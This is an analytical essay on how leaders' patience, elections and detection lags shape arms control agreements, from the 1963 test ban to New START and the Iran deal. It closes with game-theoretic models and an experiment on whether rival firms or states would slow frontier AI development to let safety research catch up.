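Before the November midterms in the United States, Vice President JD Vance wrote to Tehran to propose direct talks. Republicans lost ground in the vote, and Vance wrote afterwards that "The reason we lost is the war", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). But Trump, who can't run again, said on 12 November that the United States didn't need a deal and moved Vance to other work.

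The contrast fits the idea that politicians with elections ahead of them have more reason to avoid a costly conflict than a president in his final term. However, Vance may have written the letter on Trump's instructions, and Trump defended the bombing as the only answer in the "long term".

Inspectors know less about Iran's nuclear program than they did under the 2015 deal. On 13 November the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the tunnels in Isfahan, where it believes Iran keeps its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to visit the site and count the material as soon as possible. Violations of any new agreement would at first take longer to detect, unless Iran let the inspectors back in.

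### Impatience or a different view of the agreement

Elections change what leaders want as well as how long they expect to stay in office. Suppose a president with a discount factor of 0.8 keeps an agreement with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A successor who shared her view of it but had a discount factor of 0.4 would drop it. So would a successor who was just as patient as she was but thought the terms so bad that mutual restraint was worth only 0.5. His critical discount factor is

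(5 − 0.5) / (5 − 1) = 1.125.

That is above 1, so he would withdraw however patient he was. Someone who sees only the withdrawal can't tell which of these successors took office.

The impatient successor and the hawk require different remedies. If the rival could respond in three months instead of a year, the impatient successor's discount factor over the lag would rise from 0.4 to about 0.8, and he would keep the agreement. Faster inspection would not change the hawk's decision. He would need better terms that raised the value of mutual restraint to at least 1.8.

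One way to tell the explanations apart is to look at how much time presidents had left in their terms. Suppose the rival responds after a year, and a president counts only what happens before his current term ends. With 2.7 years left, as Reagan and Trump had, he would break the agreement only if he discounted the future at more than about 40% a year. With 3.1 years left, as Bush had when he left the ABM Treaty, the threshold is about 50%. For Bush's decision on North Korea, it is about 17%, ignoring his hopes of a second term. Leaving election risk aside, the estimates and assumptions for elected politicians in the studies of Congress, governors and debt imply rates of only 4% to 8%.

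The result of this test depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from cheating is 9 instead of 5, all three presidents would break the agreement at any discount rate, because they would leave office too soon to suffer the consequences. But none of these withdrawals brought a large, immediate military gain.

Clinton kept both the Agreed Framework and the ABM Treaty in 2000, and Obama kept the Iran deal in 2016, though each had only months left in office. The successors who gave these agreements up had more time left in office when they did so.

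Turnover can undermine cooperation even when every leader is patient. If each American election has a 50% chance of producing a president who will drop the agreement, a rival with a discount factor of 0.85 per four-year term will value the next term's cooperation at 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.42 of this term's. This is the same figure as for the American leader with a 50% chance of re-election, although the rival's ruler may never face a vote. A ruler who expects the United States to leave has less to lose by cheating now.

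### Deals that governments never made

To find out how often changes of government end agreements, one has to count the agreements that survived such a change as well as those that ended after one. Anyone who studies only the agreements that ended will conclude that changes of government end agreements.

Even a complete list of signed agreements can understate how often changes of government prevent cooperation, because governments may refuse to sign deals they expect a successor to abandon. Suppose there are 20 possible deals, of which ten would survive any election and ten would collapse after the next one. Rivals sign all ten durable deals but only two of the fragile ones. The list would then contain 12 agreements, two of which failed, for a failure rate of 17%, although changes of government ended or prevented ten of the 20 possible deals, or 50%.

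There is evidence of some of these missing deals. President Lyndon Johnson wanted a treaty on missile defenses in the 1960s, but by the time the Soviets agreed to talks, he was nearing the end of his presidency. Clinton came close to a further agreement with North Korea before the 2000 election, but the next president started again with a policy review. In the 2021 and 2022 talks on reviving the Iran deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which President Joe Biden had no power to give.

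These examples don't show that the deals would otherwise have gone through. Johnson's successor did get a treaty, and Biden's talks with Iran also stalled over inspections and sanctions. It is also hard to tell whether a government is waiting for an election. On 31 October 2026, three days before the American midterms, Araghchi said Iran saw "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage". He didn't mention the vote and might have said the same in any other month.

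## Agreements that outlived governments, and agreements broken without elections

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 has lasted through twelve changes of US president and eight changes of leader in Moscow, unlike the four agreements that new presidents gave up. Other agreements have failed when nobody involved had much to fear from voters.

### A ban that was easy to check

The Limited Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had wanted a complete ban. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, trace the failure to reach one to a dispute over inspections. Distant seismic stations couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, and new American data, which later proved wrong, made the problem look worse than it was.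 The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites.

Its usual figure was 20 visits a year. It later treated 8 to 10 as enough to deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider five, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position", which is the fear at the center of Coe and Vaynman's theory. The negotiators avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, all sides agreed that their existing detection systems could monitor the other tests.

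Those systems detected tests quickly. On 15 January 1965, a Soviet underground test leaked radioactive debris, which the US Air Force collected in the Far East. Four days later, Secretary of State Dean Rusk raised it with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, according to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013). A deliberate test in the open air would have been even harder to hide. A leader's impatience hardly matters when the lag is four days. The leader with an even chance of re-election has an effective discount factor of 0.42 over a four-year term, but 0.998 over four days.

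A country also gained little by cheating, because it could learn most of what it needed from underground tests. Suppose testing in the atmosphere raised the payoff from 3 to only 3.5. The critical discount factor would be 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.2, and the same leader would keep the treaty even if her rival took seven years to respond.

Fast detection doesn't guarantee a fast response, though. The three powers had stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. The United States announced at the end of 1959 that it was no longer bound by the pause, but it didn't test. On 1 September 1961 Khrushchev, who faced no election and had agreed to the pause himself, began testing again. Kennedy answered with underground tests within about two weeks, but American atmospheric tests didn't resume until the following spring.

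The Joint Chiefs of Staff set four conditions for supporting the 1963 treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. One was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, which would shorten its response to any future breach. Two others were an aggressive program of permitted tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. These conditions gave the treaty's most powerful potential opponents a reason to accept it, and politicians had reason to keep it because the public feared fallout. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

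Both governments also overlooked small breaches. Under a strict grim trigger, in which a single breach ends cooperation permanently, the ban would have ended in 1965. In 1967 the Soviet government asked Washington to stop raising such incidents at all, because opponents could use them to undermine the treaty. The worst American leak, from the Baneberry test in December 1970, sent a cloud 8,000 feet into the air and radioactive particles into Canada. State Department officials described a "gentleman's agreement" not to publicize such incidents.

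The terms that made the treaty durable also limited what it achieved. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, judged that it did little to limit the superpowers' arms race because underground tests stayed legal. The treaty also required so little patience that we can infer almost nothing from its survival about how patient the governments were.

### New START and two elections

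New START was more demanding. From 5 February 2011 it limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two countries exchanged data regularly and could inspect each other's nuclear bases at short notice, according to NTI's *The End of New START*.

Trump called the treaty one-sided soon after taking office in 2017, but he didn't withdraw, and both countries met its limits on schedule in February 2018. Neither gave up much by staying in. By September 2022 the United States had 659 deployed launchers and 1,420 warheads, and Russia had 540 launchers and 1,549 warheads. Both militaries had planned their new weapons assuming the limits would hold. Defense-minded senators also had Obama's modernization money to protect.

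The treaty was due to expire 16 days after the 2021 inauguration. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Trump offered a short extension in late 2020 if Russia accepted a freeze on all warheads and new verification, and Russia refused. Biden then agreed to the full five-year extension the treaty allowed. A change of government therefore helped save the treaty, though Trump might have extended it himself in a second consecutive term. The two presidents faced the same rival over the same treaty but differed in the terms they would accept.

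### Japan and the naval limits

The Washington Naval Treaty, which took effect in August 1923, limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of five to three. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936.

By 1934, Japan had changed prime minister ten times since the Washington Naval Treaty took effect in 1923, and the treaty had stayed in force each time. The government that gave notice of withdrawal that year didn't owe its position to voters. Naval officers had murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932, and no party leader headed a cabinet again until after the Second World War. The new prime minister, Okada Keisuke, was an admiral, and the navy had recently forced out many of the officers who supported the treaty.

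Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, which allowed its rivals two years to prepare. An impatient government would have built in secret and enjoyed the advantage while it lasted. Japan did use the time to design the battleship *Yamato*, which at about 64,000 tons was nearly twice the limit for a single ship, and American intelligence misjudged the size of its guns until after the war. But one ship couldn't make up for the 70% expansion of the American fleet that Congress approved in 1940, which was far more than Japan could match.

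The unequal ratio is a better explanation, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to leave. Japan demanded equality at talks in London in late 1934, and the United States and Britain refused. This looks a little like Fearon's standoff. But many Japanese officers seem to have preferred no treaty at all, and they would not have found the existing one worth keeping however patient they were.

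### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect on 26 March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but includes no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

By then the Soviet government had already set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid military work on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, later wrote that it employed more than 30,000 people at its height. By his account, a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tons of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilize.

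Outsiders' one early clue came in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, but Moscow blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Solid evidence came only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin's government admitted to the program in 1992.

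The table shows how patient a government would have to be to hold back if it expected a response at each of these dates. It uses the usual payoffs of 3 for restraint and 1 for an arms race.

| Date of response | Lag | Highest annual discount rate, cheating pays 5 | Highest annual discount rate, cheating pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First American questions, March 1980** | 5 years | 14% | 5.8% |
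| **Pasechnik's defection, October 1989** | 14.6 years | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| **Russian admission, April 1992** | 17 years | 4.1% | 1.7% |

Of the discount rates compared earlier, only the British Treasury's 3.5% is low enough to deter cheating over a lag of 14.6 years, and only if the payoff from cheating is 5. A government doesn't have to be unusually short-sighted to cheat under these conditions. If the United States had been able to prove its suspicions in 1980, a member of Congress with the estimated discount rate of about 8% and no fear of losing office would have been patient enough not to cheat.

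The program continued through the deaths of Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko and for most of Gorbachev's time in power. Gorbachev's record offers the best comparison among these cases. In 1987 he signed the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American inspectors into Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles as promised. In the same years it kept violating a treaty that had no inspectors. Gorbachev's patience and prospects of staying in office were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

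The comparison is imperfect because Gorbachev inherited the biological program, and historians disagree about how much control he had over it. Closing it openly would have meant admitting that his predecessors had lied. The two treaties also covered weapons of very different military value. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, partly because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal.

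Because the convention had no inspections, it also gave the United States no way to show that it had stopped its program. Many Soviet officials believed that the Americans had secretly kept it, which was a reason to keep their own.

Earlier proof might not have been enough. After Pasechnik defected, Britain and the United States pressed Gorbachev in private, sent experts to four sites in January 1991 and later paid to dismantle some of the plants. They never restarted their own programs. A government that expects this response loses little of military value when its rival finds out, so even perfect detection may not deter it.

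Governments had spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991, and inspections continued until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001.

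According to American officials, Russia began testing the 9M729, a cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty, as early as 2008, and they had serious doubts about it by the end of 2011. The Obama administration raised the matter privately in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but stayed in the treaty. By early 2019 Russia had deployed four battalions with nearly 100 missiles, according to press reports. Russia insisted that the missile's range was only 480 kilometers, too short for the ban to apply. Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The United States tested a ground-launched missile 16 days later.

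Detection took about three years, and the military response came after eleven. With the usual payoffs, a three-year lag deters any government that discounts the future at less than 23% a year, but an eleven-year lag deters only those that discount it at less than 6.3%. Better intelligence could have removed at most three of the eleven years. Inspections might not have helped much either, since they covered listed missile sites and Russia could have tested elsewhere.

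Elections can't explain Russia's tests, which started around the time Putin handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev and continued after he took it back. Putin had complained in 2007 that Russia's neighbors were free to build the missiles that the treaty barred Russia from having, so he probably valued mutual restraint less than Gorbachev had.

An election may better explain the American withdrawal. Trump left a treaty that Obama had kept, though both had much the same evidence about the missile. Trump's officials also wanted intermediate-range missiles for use against China, which had never been part of the treaty. By then, both the American and Russian governments saw a two-country ban as a worse deal than it had been in 1987.

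### Russia suspends New START

On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. His next election was a year away and posed no threat to him. He blamed American support for Ukraine, which Russia had invaded a year earlier. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had refused to restart them. Now it also stopped sending data but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

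Russia gained no obvious military lead from this. It withdrew cooperation on one subject to punish the United States over another, even though the United States had kept to New START. The two-choice game leaves out this possibility because in it each state punishes only violations of the agreement.

The suspension also gives a rough test of monitoring without inspectors. American officials reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they based this judgment on satellites and other remote methods. But the State Department also said three years in a row that it couldn't confirm Russian compliance with the limit, according to NTI. Remote monitoring seems good enough to rule out a large build-up but not to count individual warheads, and a handful of extra warheads would matter little in an arsenal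 of 1,550.

### After 5 February 2026

New START expired with nothing to replace it, although Putin had offered in September 2025 to observe its limits for one more year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called the offer a "good idea" but never formally replied, and that on the day of expiry he said he wanted a new and better treaty. Six days later, Russian Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament that Russia would keep to the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

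Lavrov's statement publicly announced a trigger strategy that is not part of any treaty. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* that at the end of September 2026 there was still no sign that either country had deployed extra warheads or launchers. American officials denied making any informal agreement.

Each side knows that the other could answer a build-up. The Federation of American Scientists estimate how quickly the United States could add warheads:

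- **Bombers:** up to 800 weapons, beginning within days or weeks
- **Submarines:** realistically 400 to 500 warheads, over many months
- **Land-based missiles:** up to 400 warheads, with some of the work taking several years

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines, and could load its bombers fairly quickly. Since both sides could expand, neither would stay ahead for long, which makes expanding first less tempting.

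Seven or eight months of restraint is still weak evidence that the threat works. Both countries may have had other priorities, and the American modernization program is already late. American policy may also be moving away from a larger strategic force for unrelated reasons. In August the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) described plans to rely more on tactical weapons and put less weight on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. The second change would weaken the case for more long-range weapons.

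After the INF Treaty ended, Russia pledged not to be the first to deploy intermediate-range missiles. NATO governments dismissed the pledge because they believed Russia had already deployed one, the 9M729. Russia formally dropped the pledge in August 2025.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement gave no timetable and, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), set out no steps toward limits. Analysts cited in Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) thought Trump wanted to improve his standing after his party lost control of Congress that month. If they are right, an election defeat made a president more interested in diplomacy, or at least in appearing to pursue it.

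In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests that all three countries promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China has about 492 by his estimate, and would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher, so no country would have to cut anything. Satellites can count launchers, so the promise would need no inspectors. Like the test ban of 1963, it would cover only what each side can already see. It would not limit warheads, and China is on course to go from more than 600 of them now to over 1,000 by 2030.

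### Comparing the cases

The table counts changes of leader in the two main rivals up to the end of each agreement, including the change that brought in the leader who ended it. For the biological weapons treaty, it counts changes in Moscow while the breach continued.

| Agreement | Years in force | Leadership changes survived | Who ended it | Detection lag | View it favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
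| **Washington Naval Treaty** | 1923–1936 | 12 | Japan, with notice | None for the exit | Patience makes agreement harder (weakly) |
| **Test moratorium** | 1958–1961 | 1 | Soviet Union | None, but slow response | Monitoring and design |
| **Limited Test Ban Treaty** | 1963 to now | 20 | Nobody | Four days in 1965 | Monitoring and design |
| **ABM Treaty** | 1972–2002 | 11 | United States, with notice | Years for a Soviet radar, none for the exit | None clearly |
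| **Biological Weapons Convention** | 1975 to now | 3 | Nobody, but the Soviet Union broke it | 14.6 years | Monitoring and design |
| **SALT II** | Never in force, observed 1979–1986 | 4 | United States | Short for launchers | None clearly |
| **INF Treaty** | 1988–2019 | 9 | Russia broke it, United States left | About 3 years, 11 to respond | Monitoring and design |
| **Agreed Framework** | 1994–2002 | 1 | Both sides | Years for enrichment, days for plutonium | Monitoring and design (partly) |
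| **New START** | 2011–2026 | 4 | Russia suspended it, then it expired | None for the suspension | Monitoring and design until 2023, then none |
| **Iran nuclear deal** | 2016–2018 | 1 | United States | Short at declared sites | Patience makes agreement harder (weakly) |

No case clearly supports the view that elections make governments too impatient, or clearly shows voters making a leader keep an agreement, although McGillivray and Smith would expect cases of the second kind to be rare. In several cases, the simplest explanation is that a government came to dislike the terms, which is not the main focus of any of the four views.

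The Soviet Union, Russia and North Korea, all closed states, ran the secret programs in the table, while the United States left its agreements openly. This fits the argument that open societies are easier to monitor, but most of the evidence comes from American intelligence agencies, which were looking for violations by other countries, not by the United States.

Ten cases can't settle much. Suppose one view implies a 60% chance of a given outcome in each case and a rival view implies 40%. If that outcome occurred in seven of ten independent cases, the odds would shift toward the first view by about 5 to 1. But seven of the ten actual cases involve Washington and Moscow, often with the same leaders and the same disputes. If ten related cases carry only as much information as five independent ones, the shift is closer to 2 to 1. Reasonable people could also fill in the last column differently.

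Larger samples exist for other kinds of agreement. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from some 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004. His count covers formal exits, so it would not include a secret breach like the Soviet one. *Hello, goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, studied about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members and when important members had already left. Nationalist governments were not the main cause. This pattern resembles the American departures from SALT II and the Iran deal more than cheating for a quick gain.

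The closest test of how leadership change affects agreements comes from military alliances. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel looked at new leaders who relied on different social groups from their predecessors. Such changes made autocracies more likely to break an alliance early but had no clear effect on democracies. This supports the view that elected governments are reliable partners, but it fits poorly with the four American cases. Alliances may be easier to keep than arms agreements, because allies usually want each other to be strong, while partners in an arms agreement are also rivals.

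## How much patience restraint in AI development would need

A country that develops AI faster than anyone can make it safe may endanger itself as well as its rival, whereas secretly building extra missiles mainly endangers the rival. It therefore has a reason to hold back on AI even if the rival never retaliates. How much patience restraint requires then depends partly on how great the shared danger is and how soon it would arrive.

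In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon backed the idea, but each company may fear that rivals will press ahead if it slows down. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government making them. The players in its model are firms, and the paper suggests only in a footnote that the results "might also apply to US-China AI competition".

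### A race with a shared danger

Two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and can change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits.

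Until then, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate, β. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means moving along the threshold at speed g.

Suppose both firms start level with the threshold and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β), and if both race, at α − β. With a discount rate of r, the two paths are worth

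pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

for each unit of current profit. Pacing is worth at least as much when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever the other does.

A higher cutoff determines whether racing can last. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α of growth in its own profits, and its rival doesn't slow down in return. The firm gains safety only briefly, until its rival overtakes it. Slowing down alone is therefore worth it only if λ > (1 − g)α.

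| Hazard above the threshold | What can last | With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Between the cutoffs, restraint by the firms is possible but not certain, as it is for two states whose discount factors are above the critical level. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger can sustain pacing in this range.

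Rivalry does less harm in this model than one might expect. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, so that each firm's gains from AI progress come mostly at the other's expense, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05. This is because the firms then have little to lose by slowing down together.

If one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up. The leader may let it catch up, either by pausing or by moving along the threshold, and then both firms pace. So pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. If safety is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever and accept the danger.

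### When patience matters

The discount rate, r, appears in the values of both pacing and racing but cancels out of the comparison, so neither cutoff depends on patience when risk is constant. A firm that races gets faster growth and a constant danger from the first moment, and discounting shrinks both in the same proportion.

This changes if the danger increases as AI gets further ahead of safety. Suppose the hazard is κ times the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then calculate an "effective hazard", which is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same, and compare it with the cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and κ = 6.41, their formula gives:

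| Discount rate, r | Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.12 | Pacing only |
| **3** | 0.90 | Racing or pacing |
| **5** | 0.62 | Racing or pacing |
| **6.5** | About 0.50 | On the border |
| **8** | 0.41 | Racing only |

The actual danger is the same in every row. A racing firm moves away from the threshold gradually, so the early part of the race is profitable and fairly safe, and an impatient firm gives most weight to that part. At r = 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345, but at r = 8 racing is worth slightly more.

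In the r = 3 row, neither firm can bring about pacing by itself. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races throughout. The firm that slowed down ends up with 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have made by racing from the start.

At r = 8, even the threat of retaliation can't sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount heavily enough, two firms that start level with the threshold race in every equilibrium, including those with elaborate punishments. In this example, firms discount heavily enough if r plus the effective hazard exceeds 5.

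The benefit of faster safety research also depends on patience. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.7, two firms with r = 3 would move into the region where only pacing can last. Two firms with r = 8 would keep racing however fast safety advanced, because the effective hazard would stay below the lower cutoff.

Very patient firms have a riskier option. If risk is constant and lies between the two cutoffs, and r + λ is less than α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing beyond the safety threshold and both do better than they would by pacing. Only patient firms will do this, because each must wait for its turn. This slightly supports the argument that patience can make rivals more dangerous.

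The model doesn't fix the length of a unit of time, so these values of r are not annual discount rates. If a unit is ten years, r = 3 means 30% a year and r = 8 means 80%. On that assumption, most decision-makers whose discount rates economists have estimated are easily patient enough. But the model requires r to be larger than α − β, so it can't represent a government that discounts at 5% a year while joint racing makes profits grow at 10%.

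### Models that nobody outside can see

AI companies train models, test them and use them internally before releasing them. In another version of the game, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, and produces profits and danger only once the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races is ahead by (1 − g)L when its rival finds out, and it can keep that lead because the rival can't develop faster than full speed.

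Below the lower cutoff, pacing still can't last at any lag. Above the upper cutoff, it can last at every lag, because the danger alone holds the firms back. Between the cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above the upper one, there is a longest lag at which pacing can last.

Their formula for this limit is simple when risk is constant. With the same values of α, β and g and a time unit of ten years, racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. The two cutoffs are then hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

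| Hazard per year | Longest lag, discounting at 15% a year | At 30% a year | At 80% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **6%** | 2.1 years | 11 months | 3.5 months |
| **7.5%** | 6.3 years | 2.7 years | 11 months |
| **9%** | 14 years | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |

When firms can hide their progress, patience matters even if the hazard is constant. The size of the hazard matters at least as much. At a 30% discount rate, raising it from 6% to 9% a year makes the longest tolerable lag almost seven times longer.

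If the lag were six months, pacing would fail only for the least patient firms facing the smallest danger. But the model probably understates the value of a secret lead. In it, an AI system brings its owner no benefit before release, whereas a company could use an unreleased system to speed up its own research. A government could also keep a military system secret for much longer than a company would keep a product secret.

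Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models, follow their internal research. This would be much harder for rival governments, because an evaluator who could measure a secret model might also learn how to copy it or attack the computers it runs on. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem with inspecting military bases.

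### A lead that ends the contest

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that gets ahead makes more money, but its rival keeps competing. Some people think, however, that the first country to build advanced AI could disarm its rivals or permanently dominate them, which would leave nobody able to retaliate.

If both sides knew when such a finish line would come, neither would have a reason to hold back in the last round, so restraint would fail in the earlier rounds too. An uncertain finish avoids this but weakens the threat of punishment. Suppose, in the running example, that once restraint breaks down, one side soon wins the race for good. The winner gets 5 a year and the loser nothing. With even odds, each side can expect an average of 2.5 a year, which is a much milder punishment for cheating than a permanent arms race at 1 a year. The critical discount factor therefore rises from 0.5 to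 0.8. If starting early gave the cheat a 60% chance of winning, its average would be 3, the same as under restraint, and no amount of patience would be enough to sustain restraint.

If one state cheats by racing, its rival can prevent it from winning if it quickly starts racing too. Suppose a state that races alone has a 10% chance each month of reaching a decisive lead. Suppose also that once its rival responds, neither side can reach one, and each receives a payoff of 1 a year.

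| Rival responds after | Chance of a decisive lead by then | Highest annual discount rate compatible with restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **1 month** | 10% | 705% |
| **3 months** | 27% | 151% |
| **5 months** | 41% | 40% |
| **6 months** | 47% | 12% |
| **7 months** | 52% | None |

Almost any government is patient enough to hold back if its rival would respond within three months, but none is if the response would take seven. Patience therefore decides the outcome only when the response time falls between the two. For example, a leader with an even chance of re-election, who discounts at about 21% a year, would hold back if the rival took five months to respond but not if it took six.

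The monthly chance of 10% is invented, and nobody knows whether AI can give a country this kind of lead. A state that saw its rival pulling ahead might also threaten the rival's program as well as speed up its own. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals, one by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, for sustaining cooperation between the United States and China through threats to sabotage or destroy each other's data centers. Such a threat could still work when a state was too far behind to catch up, though carrying it out could start a war.

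A decisive lead would also make racing less dangerous for the winner, who could stop afterwards and let safety catch up. In the rising-risk example, with ten-year units, a firm that races for ten years has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. If it races for one year and then pauses until it is back at the threshold, the chance is about 3%. A government that believed one year was enough to win might well take that risk, however much it valued the future.

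### Harm within a leader's own term

The shared danger can also make patience less necessary. If racing is likely to cause a disaster soon, even a leader who thinks only a few years ahead has a reason to slow down.

Putting the leader who discounts at 21% a year in the rising-risk example shows how much this matters. Only the pace of the race changes, and it depends on how many years make up one unit of time.

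| Years in one unit of time | Chance of disaster within four years of racing | Her discount rate per unit | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | 23% | 2.1 | Pacing only |
| **20** | 6% | 4.3 | Racing or pacing |
| **40** | 1.6% | 8.6 | Racing only |

The leader's patience is the same in each row. If the danger develops quickly, two leaders with her patience choose restraint. If it takes four times as long to develop, they race, even though the eventual danger is just as great. In this model, elected governments have more difficulty handling slow-moving risks than fast-moving ones.

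The calculation assumes that a leader faces a constant risk of losing office. A leader with a fixed departure date is harder to deter, because a disaster in the model only ends future payoffs and she has few left. She would have to fear something more, such as her own death, public blame or the harm to her country. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took account of a disaster's harm to everyone else, and most governments would presumably consider some of that harm.

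To choose restraint, a president would also have to believe in the danger. One who thinks that talk of AI disasters is exaggerated will race however patient he is. Voters may not correct him, since they gave no credit for preventing natural disasters.

### Experiments on AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a simple AI race in pairs. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average race lasted nine rounds.

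Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one, compared with 1.0 and 0.6 for safe choices. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they tied. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

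The experimenters registered two predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk, which they measured separately, to predict their choices, but found no such link.

The rules may partly explain the first result, because one unsafe choice is enough to win against a player who always chooses safely. These are the average payoffs in a nine-round race against such a rival:

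| Maximum risk | Always safe | Unsafe once, then safe | Always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| **60%** | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| **90%** | 59 | 99 | 12 |

The temptation to edge ahead and then play safely is nearly the same at 60% as at 90%. A prize that goes entirely to whoever is ahead, even slightly, resembles the decisive lead that some people expect from AI.

Looking for other patterns in the data, Fernández Domingos and Han found that when players were level, a rival's unsafe choice in one round nearly doubled a player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next. Players who began with an unsafe choice also tended to choose unsafely more often later.

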